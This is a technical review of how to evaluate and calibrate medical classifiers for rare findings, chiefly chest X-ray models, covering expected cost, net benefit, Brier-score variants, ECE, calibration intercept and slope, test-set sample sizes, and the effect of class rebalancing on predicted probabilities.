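Expected cost = C₁ × π × (1 − sensitivity) + C₂ × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Here C₁ is the penalty for a missed case, C₂ the penalty for a false alarm and π the prevalence. An analyst can measure sensitivity and specificity on a test set with many positives, then set π to the prevalence expected at the hospital. This avoids discarding or duplicating images to match that prevalence, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at the hospital.

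With a cost of 19 for a missed case, a cost of 1 for a false alarm and a prevalence of 1%, the corrected classifier has an expected cost of 0.13 per radiograph. Flagging nobody has an expected cost of 0.19, and flagging everyone has one of 0.99. Ferrer divides the classifier's expected cost by the smaller of these two, which gives a normalized cost of 0.68. A value above 1 means the hospital would do better to ignore the image. If the uncorrected classifier uses the same 5% threshold, its normalized cost is 4.0.

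At a fixed threshold, expected cost and net benefit contain the same information. Net benefit here equals the prevalence minus one-nineteenth of the expected cost. Ferrer prefers the normalized cost because a value of 1 always marks the break-even point, while readers have to compare net benefit with two default strategies.

Net benefit and expected cost differ in how the threshold is chosen. Net benefit uses a threshold derived from the harms and applies it to the stated probabilities. According to Van Calster and colleagues, users of expected cost try every threshold and keep the one with the lowest expected cost. For the uncorrected classifier, that would be a stated probability of 84%, which corresponds to a true risk of 5%. Its expected cost then falls to 0.13, the same as for the corrected version, so tuning the threshold hides the miscalibration. For ADNEX, the threshold with the lowest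 expected cost was 6% before recalibration and 15% afterwards, and the expected cost was identical.

The right practice depends on what the hospital will receive. If the product outputs only a flag, its developers can tune the threshold in advance, and nobody will see the probabilities. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks but adds that developers should fix the decision rule first and test it together with the model. Tuning the threshold on the test data overstates the performance users will see. If doctors see the probabilities and apply their own thresholds, net benefit at those thresholds is a less misleading test.

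### Cost ratios implied by common measures

A developer who reports accuracy or a Brier score has also assumed something about harms. Ferrer shows that accuracy is one minus the expected cost when both kinds of error are given the same weight. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, assumes that the harm of an error is inversely proportional to how common the patient's true class is. It therefore treats a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at 1% prevalence, and 499 times as bad at 0.2%. This is hard to justify clinically, because rarity doesn't make a hernia more dangerous.

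Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) examine such assumptions systematically in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They call a measure decision-aligned if it always ranks models in the same order as their average usefulness over some weighting of possible harms. For yes-or-no decisions, they give these results:

| Measure | Thresholds that receive weight |
|---|---|
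| Accuracy | Only 50% |
| Brier score | All thresholds from 0% to 100% equally |
| Log loss | All thresholds, with the most weight near 0% and 100% |
| Expected calibration error | No weighting reproduces its rankings |

Developers commonly train classifiers to minimise log loss, the average of −log(p) for positives and −log(1 − p) for negatives. The Brier score puts half its weight on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm would be worse than a missed case, and few doctors reading chest X-rays would agree with that. Schneider and colleagues recommend stating a plausible weighting of thresholds and averaging over it. In their experiments, the resulting measures matched the usefulness of the decisions and the conventional ones did not. This is partly because they build the measures from those decisions, so the practical difficulty is choosing the weighting.

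In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) propose giving equal weight to every threshold within a range that clinicians consider plausible, and none to the rest. Assel and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the Brier score is unsuitable for judging clinical value because it averages over thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues accept this criticism but show that limiting the range answers it. To calculate their version of the score, an analyst replaces every predicted probability outside the range with the nearest end of the range, computes the Brier score, and subtracts the score that a perfect model would get after the same replacement.

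They tried this on four models that predict breast cancer, where the thresholds proposed for preventive treatment include 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The model they had adapted to a 2% threshold had a Brier score of 0.0415, worse than the 0.0263 of the other three, and its AUROC of 0.591 was below the best, 0.606. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, it had the best score of the four, 0.00055 against 0.00066. A developer who chose by overall Brier score or AUROC would have discarded the most useful model for this decision.

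Few researchers evaluate models this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to analyse 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences outside healthcare, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers used accuracy. At the healthcare conference, AUROC was the most common measure. Fewer than 15% used proper scores such as the Brier score or log loss.

### Averaging over a range of prevalence

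Developers often don't know the prevalence at the hospitals that will use their model, so the threshold is not the only uncertain quantity. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues show that AUROC already averages over prevalence, although nobody chose how it does so.

They show that, for a calibrated model, AUROC is an average of accuracies at a threshold of 50%, each measured in a different hypothetical population. The average is over radiographs drawn at random from the test set, reweighted so that positives and negatives count equally. If a radiograph has a probability of t, the corresponding population has a prevalence of 1 − t, and the model's probabilities are corrected for that prevalence before accuracy is measured.

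The model's own scores therefore determine which prevalences count. For the classifier with an AUROC of 0.90, only about 12% of the weight falls on prevalences below 5%, where many chest X-ray findings lie, and another 12% falls on prevalences above 95%. A different classifier would have different weights, so Flores and colleagues consider AUROC unreliable even for comparing models trained on the same data. Their objection is fair when AUROC is treated as a summary of decisions, but it goes too far when the aim is only to compare rankings, because the share of correctly ordered pairs means the same thing for every model.

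In their alternative, the developer specifies one cost ratio and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. Net benefit, redefined slightly to credit true negatives instead of penalising false positives, is then averaged over that range. The weighting is uniform in the log odds of prevalence, because prevalence can differ by orders of magnitude. In a range from 1% to 19%, roughly that of pneumothorax in the collections Xu and colleagues tested, half the weight would fall below 4.6%.

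Flores and colleagues prove that a log loss with clipped scores gives the average net benefit directly, without a separate calculation at each prevalence. With a 5% threshold and this range of prevalences, a radiograph that scores above 84% on a balanced scale should be flagged at every prevalence, and one that scores below 18% should not be flagged at any. The exact score affects the decision only between these limits, so the measure ignores differences outside them.

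Flores and colleagues demonstrate the approach on predictions of death in intensive care. The model had a higher AUROC and higher accuracy for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. When they compared the groups at equal prevalence, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients, and nearly all of the model's miscalibration was in that group. They acknowledge that the data included too few African American patients to support a general conclusion, but the example shows that AUROC and unadjusted accuracy can both be higher for the group on which a model performs worse. The method also relies on the prevalence-shift assumption and keeps the cost ratio fixed. Letting both prevalence and the cost ratio vary produces formulas they consider too opaque for practical use.

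### When people disagree about the harms

Critics can point out that the decision threshold this approach depends on is a matter of opinion. The proposed breast cancer thresholds differ by almost a factor of two, and those for ADNEX by a factor of eight. Patients also differ in how much they fear a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary procedure.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* argues that people can usually infer an acceptable exchange rate from common medical practice. If doctors routinely order 20 scans to find one case, they are acting on a threshold of about 5%. Where practice varies, a decision curve can cover the whole range of thresholds. Flores, Schiff and colleagues suggest setting the lower end where the threshold becomes too low for the intervention to be worth its harms, and the upper end where no patient would wait for that much certainty.

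Doctors who disagree about the right threshold can often still agree on the model. In the table above, the corrected classifier beats the uncorrected one at every threshold, so it is the better choice at both 2% and 10%. If two models' curves cross within the plausible range of thresholds, the choice depends on the relative harms of false positives and false negatives, and a measure that leaves out those harms would hide this.

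A clinic with its own CT scanner may reasonably use a lower threshold than one that has to send patients to another town for a scan. Prevalence also differs between sites, so a net benefit measured at one hospital may not hold at another. A developer can publish results for several combinations of threshold and prevalence, but someone at each hospital still has to know which combination applies.

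The threshold formula also assumes that the hospital can follow up every flagged patient. If it can follow up only 100 of the 10,000 patients, it would choose those with the 100 highest scores, of whom about 27 would be true cases. Correcting the probabilities would not change which patients it chose. Flores, Schiff and colleagues accept that ranking measures suit such fixed quotas, provided that more people would benefit than the quota allows. The best known of these measures is the PPV among the patients selected. This concession to the other two views matters because hospitals often have limited staff and scanner time.

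### A model that reports 14 findings

The objection is most serious for a general chest X-ray classifier. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) limits decision curves to questions where the predicted risk leads to a clearly specified action. A large pneumothorax might lead to a chest drain, but "infiltration" or "lung opacity" can lead to antibiotics, a CT scan, a repeat X-ray or no action. Developers who train one network on 14 labels rarely state a harm for even one of them.

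*HyperCT* (2026) describes a model that estimates seven heart findings from chest CT scans, and suggests that the model could select patients for a heart ultrasound. It reports a positive net benefit for all seven findings over the same range of thresholds, 5% to 80%. An 80% threshold would be appropriate only if an unnecessary ultrasound were four times as harmful as finding a case is beneficial. This is implausible for such a safe test, and the plausible range of thresholds surely isn't the same for all seven findings. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold has no connection to real harms.

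An evaluation that leaves out harms still involves value judgements. In the CXR-LT rankings, for example, an improvement on a harmless finding counts as much as an equal one on pneumothorax. A developer could instead draw decision curves only for findings with a definite next step, each with its own range of thresholds. Ferrer's framework also allows more than two actions, such as treating the patient, ordering another test or doing nothing, each with its own penalty. For findings that lead to no particular action, the developer can still use AUROC and a calibration plot, since neither requires a stated harm.

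## How to measure calibration when positives are few

At 1% prevalence, a model that always predicts zero has a Brier score of only 0.01, which is why Mosquera and colleagues recommend the Balanced Brier score. The model's ECE is also 0.01, because all the radiographs fall into one group with an average predicted probability of 0 and an observed frequency of 1%. The Balanced Brier score shows that this model is useless, but it also penalises correct probabilities.

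### What the Balanced Brier score rewards

Suppose that 100,000 radiographs include 1,000 positives and 99,000 negatives. Among them is a group of 1,000 radiographs with a true risk of 10%, so 100 are positive and 900 negative. If the model gives the whole group the probability p, the group adds this much to the Balanced Brier score:

(100/1,000) × (1 − p)² + (900/99,000) × p² = 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.0091 × p²

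The group contains a tenth of all the positives but less than a hundredth of all the negatives, so errors on its positives carry far more weight in the sum. The sum is smallest when the predicted risk p is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0091), or 92%. Predicting the group's true risk of 10% adds 0.081 to the sum, while predicting 92% adds only 0.008.

For any true risk q and prevalence π, the probability that minimises the score satisfies

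p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × (1 − π)/π

This is the prevalence correction of Saerens and colleagues with a new prevalence of 50%. A model therefore gets the best expected Balanced Brier score by predicting the probabilities that would be correct if the classes were equal in size. At 1% prevalence, it would have to predict 50% for a patient whose actual risk is the average 1%.

The effect on whole models is large. The table compares three constant predictions with the invented classifier that has an AUROC of 0.90, all at 1% prevalence. The ECE values assume an unlimited test set and very narrow groups.

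| Model | Brier score | ECE | Balanced Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Always 1% | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, corrected for prevalence | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Classifier, uncorrected | 0.128 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

A classifier that always predicts 50% gets a better Balanced Brier score than one that always predicts 1%, although only the second is calibrated. It even scores better than the corrected classifier, which is calibrated and ranks the radiographs well. The uncorrected classifier scores best, despite its inflated probabilities. A developer who selected models by this score would undo the prevalence correction and report the result as an improvement.

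Looking at the two halves of the Brier score separately doesn't solve the problem, because neither is a proper measure alone. For example, a model that gives every radiograph a probability of 1 has a perfect Brier⁺ of 0.

### When equal weights make sense

A reasonable defence of the Balanced Brier score starts from a formula in Ferrer's analysis that lets the analyst choose the class proportions in the Brier score, as with expected cost. Setting both proportions to one half gives exactly half the Balanced Brier score. The Balanced Brier score is therefore an ordinary, proper score for an imaginary population in which half of the radiographs show the finding.

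The classifier's scores therefore need to refer to that population too. At 1% prevalence, an analyst can add 4.60 to the corrected classifier's log odds before computing the Balanced Brier score. The result is 0.26, the same as for the uncorrected version, and it would not change with prevalence if the mix of images within each class stayed the same. After this conversion, the score measures how well a model uses the evidence in an image and allows a fair comparison between hernia and effusion. It can no longer show whether the model's probabilities suit the hospital, because the conversion removes that information.

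Equal weights also suit someone who considers errors on the rare class worse in proportion to its rarity. That is seldom a sensible view of medical harm, but the ordinary Brier score's implied weights are not obviously better. It weights all thresholds from 0% to 100% evenly, so only a twentieth of the weight falls below 5%, where many decisions about rare findings would be made. On the converted scale at 1% prevalence, 84% of the range corresponds to true risks below 5%. This agreement with clinical thresholds is partly luck, since it comes from the prevalence rather than a judgement of harm. Flores, Schiff and colleagues get the same benefit deliberately by limiting the Brier score to a plausible range of thresholds.

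The rare class does need attention, but scoring calibration on the positives alone is the wrong remedy. Calibration concerns what share of the radiographs given a certain probability are positive, and computing that share requires the negatives too.

### Measures that take prevalence into account

Readers should compare the Brier score of 0.01 with 0.0099, the score for always predicting the 1% prevalence, rather than with zero, as they usually do. The Brier skill score, also called the scaled Brier score, makes this comparison. The preprint by Van Calster and colleagues gives the reference value as 0.09, evidently a misprint, since 0.09 is the correct value for a prevalence of 10%. With that reference, a model that always predicts zero would have a scaled score of 0.89, close to perfect. Its score with the correct reference is −0.01, slightly worse than always predicting the prevalence.

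Even a score of −0.01 makes the always-zero model look almost harmless, because squared error barely distinguishes 0% from 1%. Log loss is infinite if a model gives a true case a probability of exactly zero. Ferrer prefers log loss in medicine for this reason, arguing that a system that sometimes gives a patient with a tumour a probability of zero should probably not be in use. Log loss also reacts more strongly than the Brier score to smaller errors. If a model predicts 2% for everybody when the true rate is 1%, its Brier score is 1% higher than if it had predicted 1%, and its log loss is about 6% higher. But one confident mistake, or one wrong label, can dominate the average log loss.

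The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is simpler. It divides the number of cases by the sum of the predicted probabilities, so 1 is ideal and values below 1 mean the model predicts too many cases. Doubling every predicted probability halves the ratio, whether the finding is common or rare.

Two further numbers come from fitting a logistic regression to the test data, with the model's log odds as the only input:

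- The calibration intercept is the constant to add to every log odds so that the predicted total matches the observed one. It is 0 for a model whose total is right and negative for one that predicts too many cases.
- The calibration slope measures spread. It is 1 if the spread is right, below 1 if the stated probabilities are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too timid.

For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues found an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. The spread was about right, but the odds were too low by a factor of roughly 2.2. At 1% prevalence, the same models as before have these values:

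| Model | Scaled Brier score | O:E ratio | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | −0.01 | infinite | undefined | undefined |
| Always 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Always 50% | −24 | 0.02 | −4.60 | undefined |
| Classifier, corrected | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier, uncorrected | −12 | 0.04 | −4.60 | 1 |

The last row is the most useful. A slope of 1 with an intercept of −4.60 means that the scores have the right spread and that subtracting a single constant will correct them. No other measure in either table shows this.

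The calibration intercept and slope both use log odds, so a change from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as a change from 1% to 9%. This is useful when nearly all predicted probabilities are close to zero, but it also makes the slope sensitive to a positive case that the model gave a one-in-a-million chance. Neither number can be calculated if software rounds such probabilities to zero, so analysts have to keep the original log odds or set a small minimum probability. A plot is also needed to show how the errors vary across the range of predicted probabilities.

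### Grouping scores that are nearly all close to zero

ECE depends on how the analyst forms the groups. Analysts usually use about ten groups of equal width, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%. On a test set of 2,000 radiographs with 20 positives, the corrected classifier would put about 1,968 radiographs in the first group, including 13 positives. The other nine groups would contain 32 radiographs in total, three or four each, far too few to estimate a frequency.

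The first group is too broad to show important errors. Suppose the stated probability is 0.1% for half of its radiographs and 1.1% for the other half, while the true risk is 0.6% in both halves. The average stated probability equals the observed frequency, so the group adds nothing to ECE, even though the model understates the risk sixfold for half of the radiographs.

Groups of equal size spread the low scores out better. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) call this version adaptive calibration error. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, they report it alongside the Brier skill score on the Boston dataset MIMIC-CXR. But equal-sized groups can group the high scores too coarsely. With ten groups of 200, the top group would hold about 14 of the 20 positives and combine patients at 2% risk with patients at 50%. Several of the lower groups would contain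 no positives.

Chance also inflates ECE. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, random errors in different groups accumulate instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on any finite test set. Using more groups usually raises ECE, but Ferrer points out that with a single group, ECE is zero for any model whose average prediction matches the prevalence, even if it is poorly calibrated. The analyst therefore can't choose the number of groups by looking for the lowest ECE, and most papers use 10 or 15 by convention. Because ECE is so sensitive to grouping, *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) also reports the Brier score and relies on it when the two disagree.

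Ferrer proposes replacing ECE with calibration loss, which is the calibration error from the split Brier score or its equivalent for another proper score. For the uncorrected classifier at 1% prevalence, calibration loss makes up 93% of the Brier score, and recalibration could remove all of that loss. A developer couldn't learn this from an ECE of 0.25. The recalibration should be fitted on separate data, because fitting it to the test set exaggerates the possible gain, especially when positives are few. A poorly fitted recalibration makes the calibration loss too small, but further work on the recalibration can reveal this error.

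A smoothed calibration curve avoids groups by estimating the observed frequency as a continuous function of the stated probability. The average distance between this curve and the diagonal is the integrated calibration index. It depends on the smoothing method much as ECE depends on the groups, and for the always-zero model it is also 0.01. The curve is more informative than either summary if it is plotted legibly. On axes from 0 to 100%, nearly all the radiographs in the example lie in the bottom left corner, so the plot needs a magnified view of the range up to about 10%, or logarithmic axes. For a rare finding, the confidence interval at the upper end of the curve will often be too wide to show whether the model is well calibrated there.

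### How many positives a test set needs

The number of positives limits the precision of every measure discussed so far, including AUROC. A common estimate of the standard error of an AUROC comes from Hanley and McNeil. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, writes it out and uses it to check whether its sample is large enough:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

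Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ is the number of negatives. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random positives both outrank a random negative. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one random positive outranks two random negatives.

With an AUROC of 0.90, 20 positives and 1,980 negatives, the standard error is 0.046. More negatives would barely reduce it. The table adds approximate 95% intervals for the O:E ratio and the calibration slope of the corrected classifier, whose true values are both 1:

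| | 20 positives in 2,000 films | 200 positives in 20,000 films |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of AUROC | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| Interval for AUROC | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Interval for O:E ratio | 0.65 to 1.55 | 0.87 to 1.15 |
| Interval for calibration slope | 0.72 to 1.28 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

With 20 positives, a study could not tell a perfectly calibrated model from one that overstates the total risk by half.

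The Hanley–McNeil formula is an approximation based on a particular shape of score distribution. The invented classifier's scores are normally distributed, so the standard errors would be somewhat smaller, about 0.033 and 0.011. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on 40 drug discovery datasets. The two methods agree closely and differ most on datasets with only 8 and 16 positives.

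A more serious problem for chest X-rays is that the formula treats every image as independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. ChestX-ray14's official test set has 25,596 images from 2,797 patients, about nine per patient, so its 86 hernia images may come from far fewer people. Resampling whole patients instead of images gives more realistic intervals.

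Estimating a calibration curve takes more positives than estimating a single summary number such as the calibration slope. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on repeated samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They recommend at least 100 events (patients with the outcome) and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, summarise the resulting rules of thumb as 100 events and 100 non-events for AUROC and the calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve.

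They also simulated 100 validation studies of a COVID-19 model with samples below those numbers. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events, with outcomes generated so that the model was perfectly calibrated. The estimated calibration curves still ranged from about 0 to 30% for patients with a stated risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a stated risk of 90%. A reader who saw only one of these curves could easily have concluded that the model was badly miscalibrated.

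Riley and colleagues consider the rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the model's probabilities are spread. In the simulations reported in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) found that even 200 events can leave the calibration slope imprecise. Their simulated models had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.75. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 has more widely spread log odds, so its slope in the table is fairly precise with 200 positives. Both groups advise researchers to calculate the sample size for their own model from its expected AUROC, the prevalence and the distribution of its predictions. Software for this exists in Stata and R.

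Even the rule of thumb is hard to meet for rare findings. Collecting 200 positives requires 20,000 radiographs at 1% prevalence and 100,000 at the 0.2% prevalence of hernia in ChestX-ray14. That entire dataset, including the training images, contains only 227 images with hernia. Researchers can collect all the positives they can find and only a sample of the negatives, then weight the classes back to the real prevalence, as Ferrer's version of the Brier score allows. This reduces the number of negatives needed but doesn't solve the shortage of hernia images.

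Low probabilities are also difficult to verify. If 1,000 radiographs with very low scores include no hernia, the true risk among them could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is above the average for the whole dataset.

A hospital may not need a precise calibration curve to decide whether to use a classifier. Riley (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, calculates how much a larger study would be expected to improve the decision whether to use a model. In a case study on COVID-19 patients, judging net benefit this way required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A small study might therefore be enough to decide whether to use a classifier at one threshold, but not to assure doctors that about 3% of patients given a 3% risk have the condition.

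### Measured calibration of current chest X-ray models

Seelaboyina and Khan (2026), in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It*, trained six networks on ChestX-ray14 with two recipes, one that gave positives extra weight to offset their rarity and one that used ordinary log loss. On the official test set, the networks' ECEs were between 0.38 and 0.44 with the first recipe and between 0.01 and 0.02 with the second. AUROC did not reveal this difference. For DenseNet121, which Mosquera and colleagues also used, the first recipe gave an AUROC of 0.808 and an ECE of 0.390, and the second gave an AUROC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.014. The recipes also differed in other ways, but Seelaboyina and Khan attribute the miscalibration to the extra weight.

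An ECE of 0.39 is worse than that of a model that always predicts a probability of zero. The 14 findings appear in an average of 7.6% of the test images, so such a model would have an average ECE of only 0.076. The miscalibration was easy to correct, however. Averaging five of the networks with the first recipe gave an ECE of 0.397, and recalibrating each network on separate patients before averaging reduced it to 0.013.

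The low values also call for some caution because they are averages over 14 findings. Hernia appears in 0.34% of the test images. If a model assigned every image a hernia risk of zero, its ECE for hernia would be only 0.0034, which would add 0.0002 to the average. If a model overstated every hernia risk fourfold, its ECE for hernia would be about 0.01, the same as the average for the well-calibrated networks. An average ECE near 0.01 is therefore good evidence about infiltration, which appears in 24% of the images, but almost no evidence about hernia. A table with the O:E ratio and the number of positives for each finding would be much more informative.

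Averaging over patients can also hide errors. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated two public chest X-ray classifiers for pleural effusion and tested them on ChestX-ray14. Neither had a detectable overall calibration error. They then sorted the images into "pockets" of similar cases, using a model trained on separate data to predict effusion. In one pocket, with 3% of the images, both classifiers understated the probability of effusion by 23 to 28 percentage points. In another, made up mostly of images taken from front to back, as is usual for patients who can't stand, both overstated it by 5 to 8 points.

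An error of 25 points in 3% of images moves the overall average by less than one point, so a summary of the whole test set was unlikely to reveal it. But this kind of audit needs many positives. Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket only if they expect at least 10 positives in it. At average risk, a pocket needs about 100 images to meet that threshold for effusion and would need about 5,000 for hernia.

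The choice of test images can also make a classifier appear miscalibrated. Wang, Zhang and Oberst matched each positive image in MIMIC-CXR with one negative image from a patient whose earlier medical notes suggested a similar risk. AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 to 0.722, and calibration appeared to get worse too. The lower AUROC shows that the model had trouble separating patients with similar histories. The change in calibration is much less informative, because one-to-one matching raises the prevalence to 50%, and probabilities that were correct for the original patients would be far too low in the matched set.

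### Vision-language models

Some newer classifiers learn from images paired with text, and users can ask them about a finding in words without training them on labelled examples of it. Their calibration varies widely. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives results for two of them, BioMedCLIP and MedCLIP, on two chest X-ray datasets. Confidence here is the average probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer:

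| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | BioMedCLIP | 84% | 95% | 0.107 |
| COVID | MedCLIP | 79% | 50% | 0.287 |
| RSNA18 | BioMedCLIP | 50% | 79% | 0.295 |
| RSNA18 | MedCLIP | 48% | 34% | 0.141 |

BioMedCLIP was overconfident on both datasets, and MedCLIP was underconfident on both. Neither model was better calibrated on both datasets, so testing on only one would have given a misleading ranking.

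*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,600 experiments with such models on chest X-rays, eye images and tissue slides. After light training on the chest X-ray task, BioMedCLIP was better calibrated than MedCLIP, which was poorly calibrated even though it had also learned from medical images. The researchers then ranked seven calibration methods on one dataset and checked whether the ranking held on another. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, and no correlation was significantly positive. Seven methods are too few for a sensitive test, but an average near zero gives a hospital no reason to trust a method because it worked on images from elsewhere.

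These experiments measure whether a model's confidence in its chosen answer matches how often that answer is right. A model that correctly predicts "no hernia" with 99.8% confidence for nearly everyone would score very well, regardless of what it predicts for the few patients who have one.

When positives are few, even direct measurements of calibration are hard to interpret. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) plots calibration curves for classifiers built on MedCLIP and finds all of the classifiers miscalibrated to some degree. Calibration was best for cardiomegaly in the Spanish dataset PadChest, the test with the most positives. It was worst for pneumothorax in the same dataset, particularly among images from one type of X-ray machine, the subgroup with the fewest positives. Without confidence intervals, a reader can't tell whether the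 model is really worse there or the curve is erratic because so few cases determine it.

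## Whether rebalancing the training data helps or harms

Seelaboyina and Khan's training recipe, which produced badly calibrated networks, gave extra weight to positives. Many developers correct for imbalance this way because they expect a network trained mostly on negatives to miss rare findings. Several statisticians advise against it, but most of their evidence comes from models that don't use images.

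### The common corrections

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training radiographs show a pneumothorax. A developer can rebalance them in several ways:

- Undersampling keeps the 100 positives and a random 100 of the negatives, and throws away the other 9,800 images.
- Oversampling keeps every negative and draws positives repeatedly until there are 9,900 of them, so each appears about 99 times.
- SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new positives. It takes a real one, picks one of its nearest positive neighbours (usually from the closest five), and places a new case at a random point between them. Patients aged 60 and 70 might yield a synthetic patient aged 63.
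- Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the loss on each positive, here by 99.
- Focal loss shrinks the loss on cases that the network already gets right. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ for a positive and by p^γ for a negative. With the common setting γ = 2, a negative with a predicted probability of 10% keeps only 1% of its usual loss.

SMOTE suits tabular data better than images, since a blend of two radiographs looks like a double exposure. The other methods are common in chest radiology, often in combination. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) describes the system that won CXR-LT 2026, which used class weights, showed the network images with rare findings more often, and added a margin that makes the loss harder to satisfy for positives.

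Class weights can differ greatly in how strongly they favor positives. *CheX-DS* (2025) and *Med-AR* (2026) weight positives by e^(1−ρ) and negatives by e^ρ, where ρ is the share of positives. For a finding with 1% positives, a positive counts 2.7 times as much as a negative, compared with 99 times under full balancing.

*Med-AR* combines these weights with asymmetric loss, a variant of focal loss that uses γ = 1 for positives and γ = 4 for negatives. It also subtracts 0.05 from the predicted probability of each negative before computing the loss, and sets any result below zero to zero. A negative with a predicted probability under 5% therefore adds nothing to the loss.

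### What each correction does to a probability

Take a group of similar radiographs with a true risk of q, and let positives count w times as much as negatives. If the network gives the whole group a probability of p, its expected log loss is

−[w × q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when

p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q)

The weight therefore multiplies the odds by w. Showing each positive w times or keeping one in every w negatives has the same effect. In each case, the network learns the probabilities for a population in which the finding is more common. With 1% positives, full balancing adds 4.60 to every log odds, the same shift as a missed prevalence correction. SMOTE creates the same false prevalence, but it also changes what the positives look like.

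Minimising the expected focal loss with γ = 2 gives probabilities whose log odds are the true log odds divided by about 2.7, so low risks come out too high and high risks too low. This distortion is not equivalent to assuming a false prevalence. The table shows the prediction that minimises each expected loss for a finding with 1% positives. The last column uses asymmetric loss with the settings above but without the extra weights.

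| True risk | Full balancing | Mild weights | Focal loss | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 17% | 0.5% | 9% | 25% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.6% | 15% | 32% |
| 10% | 92% | 23% | 31% | 47% |
| 50% | 99% | 73% | 50% | 64% |

The values in every column rise with the true risk, so a network that minimised any of these losses perfectly would rank the radiographs in the same order and have the same AUROC. Rebalancing can improve the ranking only because real networks learn imperfectly from limited data.

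The table also shows why rebalancing seems to raise sensitivity. With full balancing, a prediction above 50% corresponds to a true risk above 1%, which is the prevalence. Training on the original data and lowering the threshold to 1% can flag the same patients.

### The case against

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested rebalancing with logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with 3 to 24 predictors, 2,500 or 5,000 patients, and an event rate of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each scenario they drew 2,000 training sets, applied undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE or no correction, and tested the models on 100,000 new patients.

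Correcting the imbalance never raised the median AUROC. The calibration intercepts were close to zero without correction, but −4.5 or lower with correction when 1% of patients had the event. The formula above predicts −4.60. Undersampling hurt the ranking most when data were scarce. With 2,500 patients and 25 events, it left about 50 patients for training.

They then modelled the risk of ovarian cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. At a 50% threshold, the standard uncorrected model had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing, or lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19%, gave sensitivities of 69% to 75% and specificities of 74% to 78%. At thresholds of 30% and above, using the rebalanced models was worse than treating nobody.

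Wallace and Dahabreh, who proposed separate Brier scores for positives and negatives, concluded that undersampling improves probability estimates for the rare class. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues reject that conclusion because a better score on the positives alone (Brier⁺) shows only that their predicted probabilities moved closer to 1. Rebalancing will nearly always look beneficial to a developer who judges it by Brier⁺.

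Logistic regression is a simple model, so in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tried six algorithms on simulated data with 8 or 16 predictors. Rebalanced models again overstated risk, though random forests trained on oversampled data were a partial exception. But rebalancing sometimes improved how well the models ranked patients by risk. When 2% of patients had the event, undersampling raised the median AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 for a support vector machine and from 0.78 to 0.82 for a random forest.

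Undersampling only improved an algorithm that was performing poorly compared with logistic regression, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on the original data. Undersampling lowered logistic regression's AUROC to 0.82. Still, the gains refute a general claim that rebalancing can't improve a ranking.

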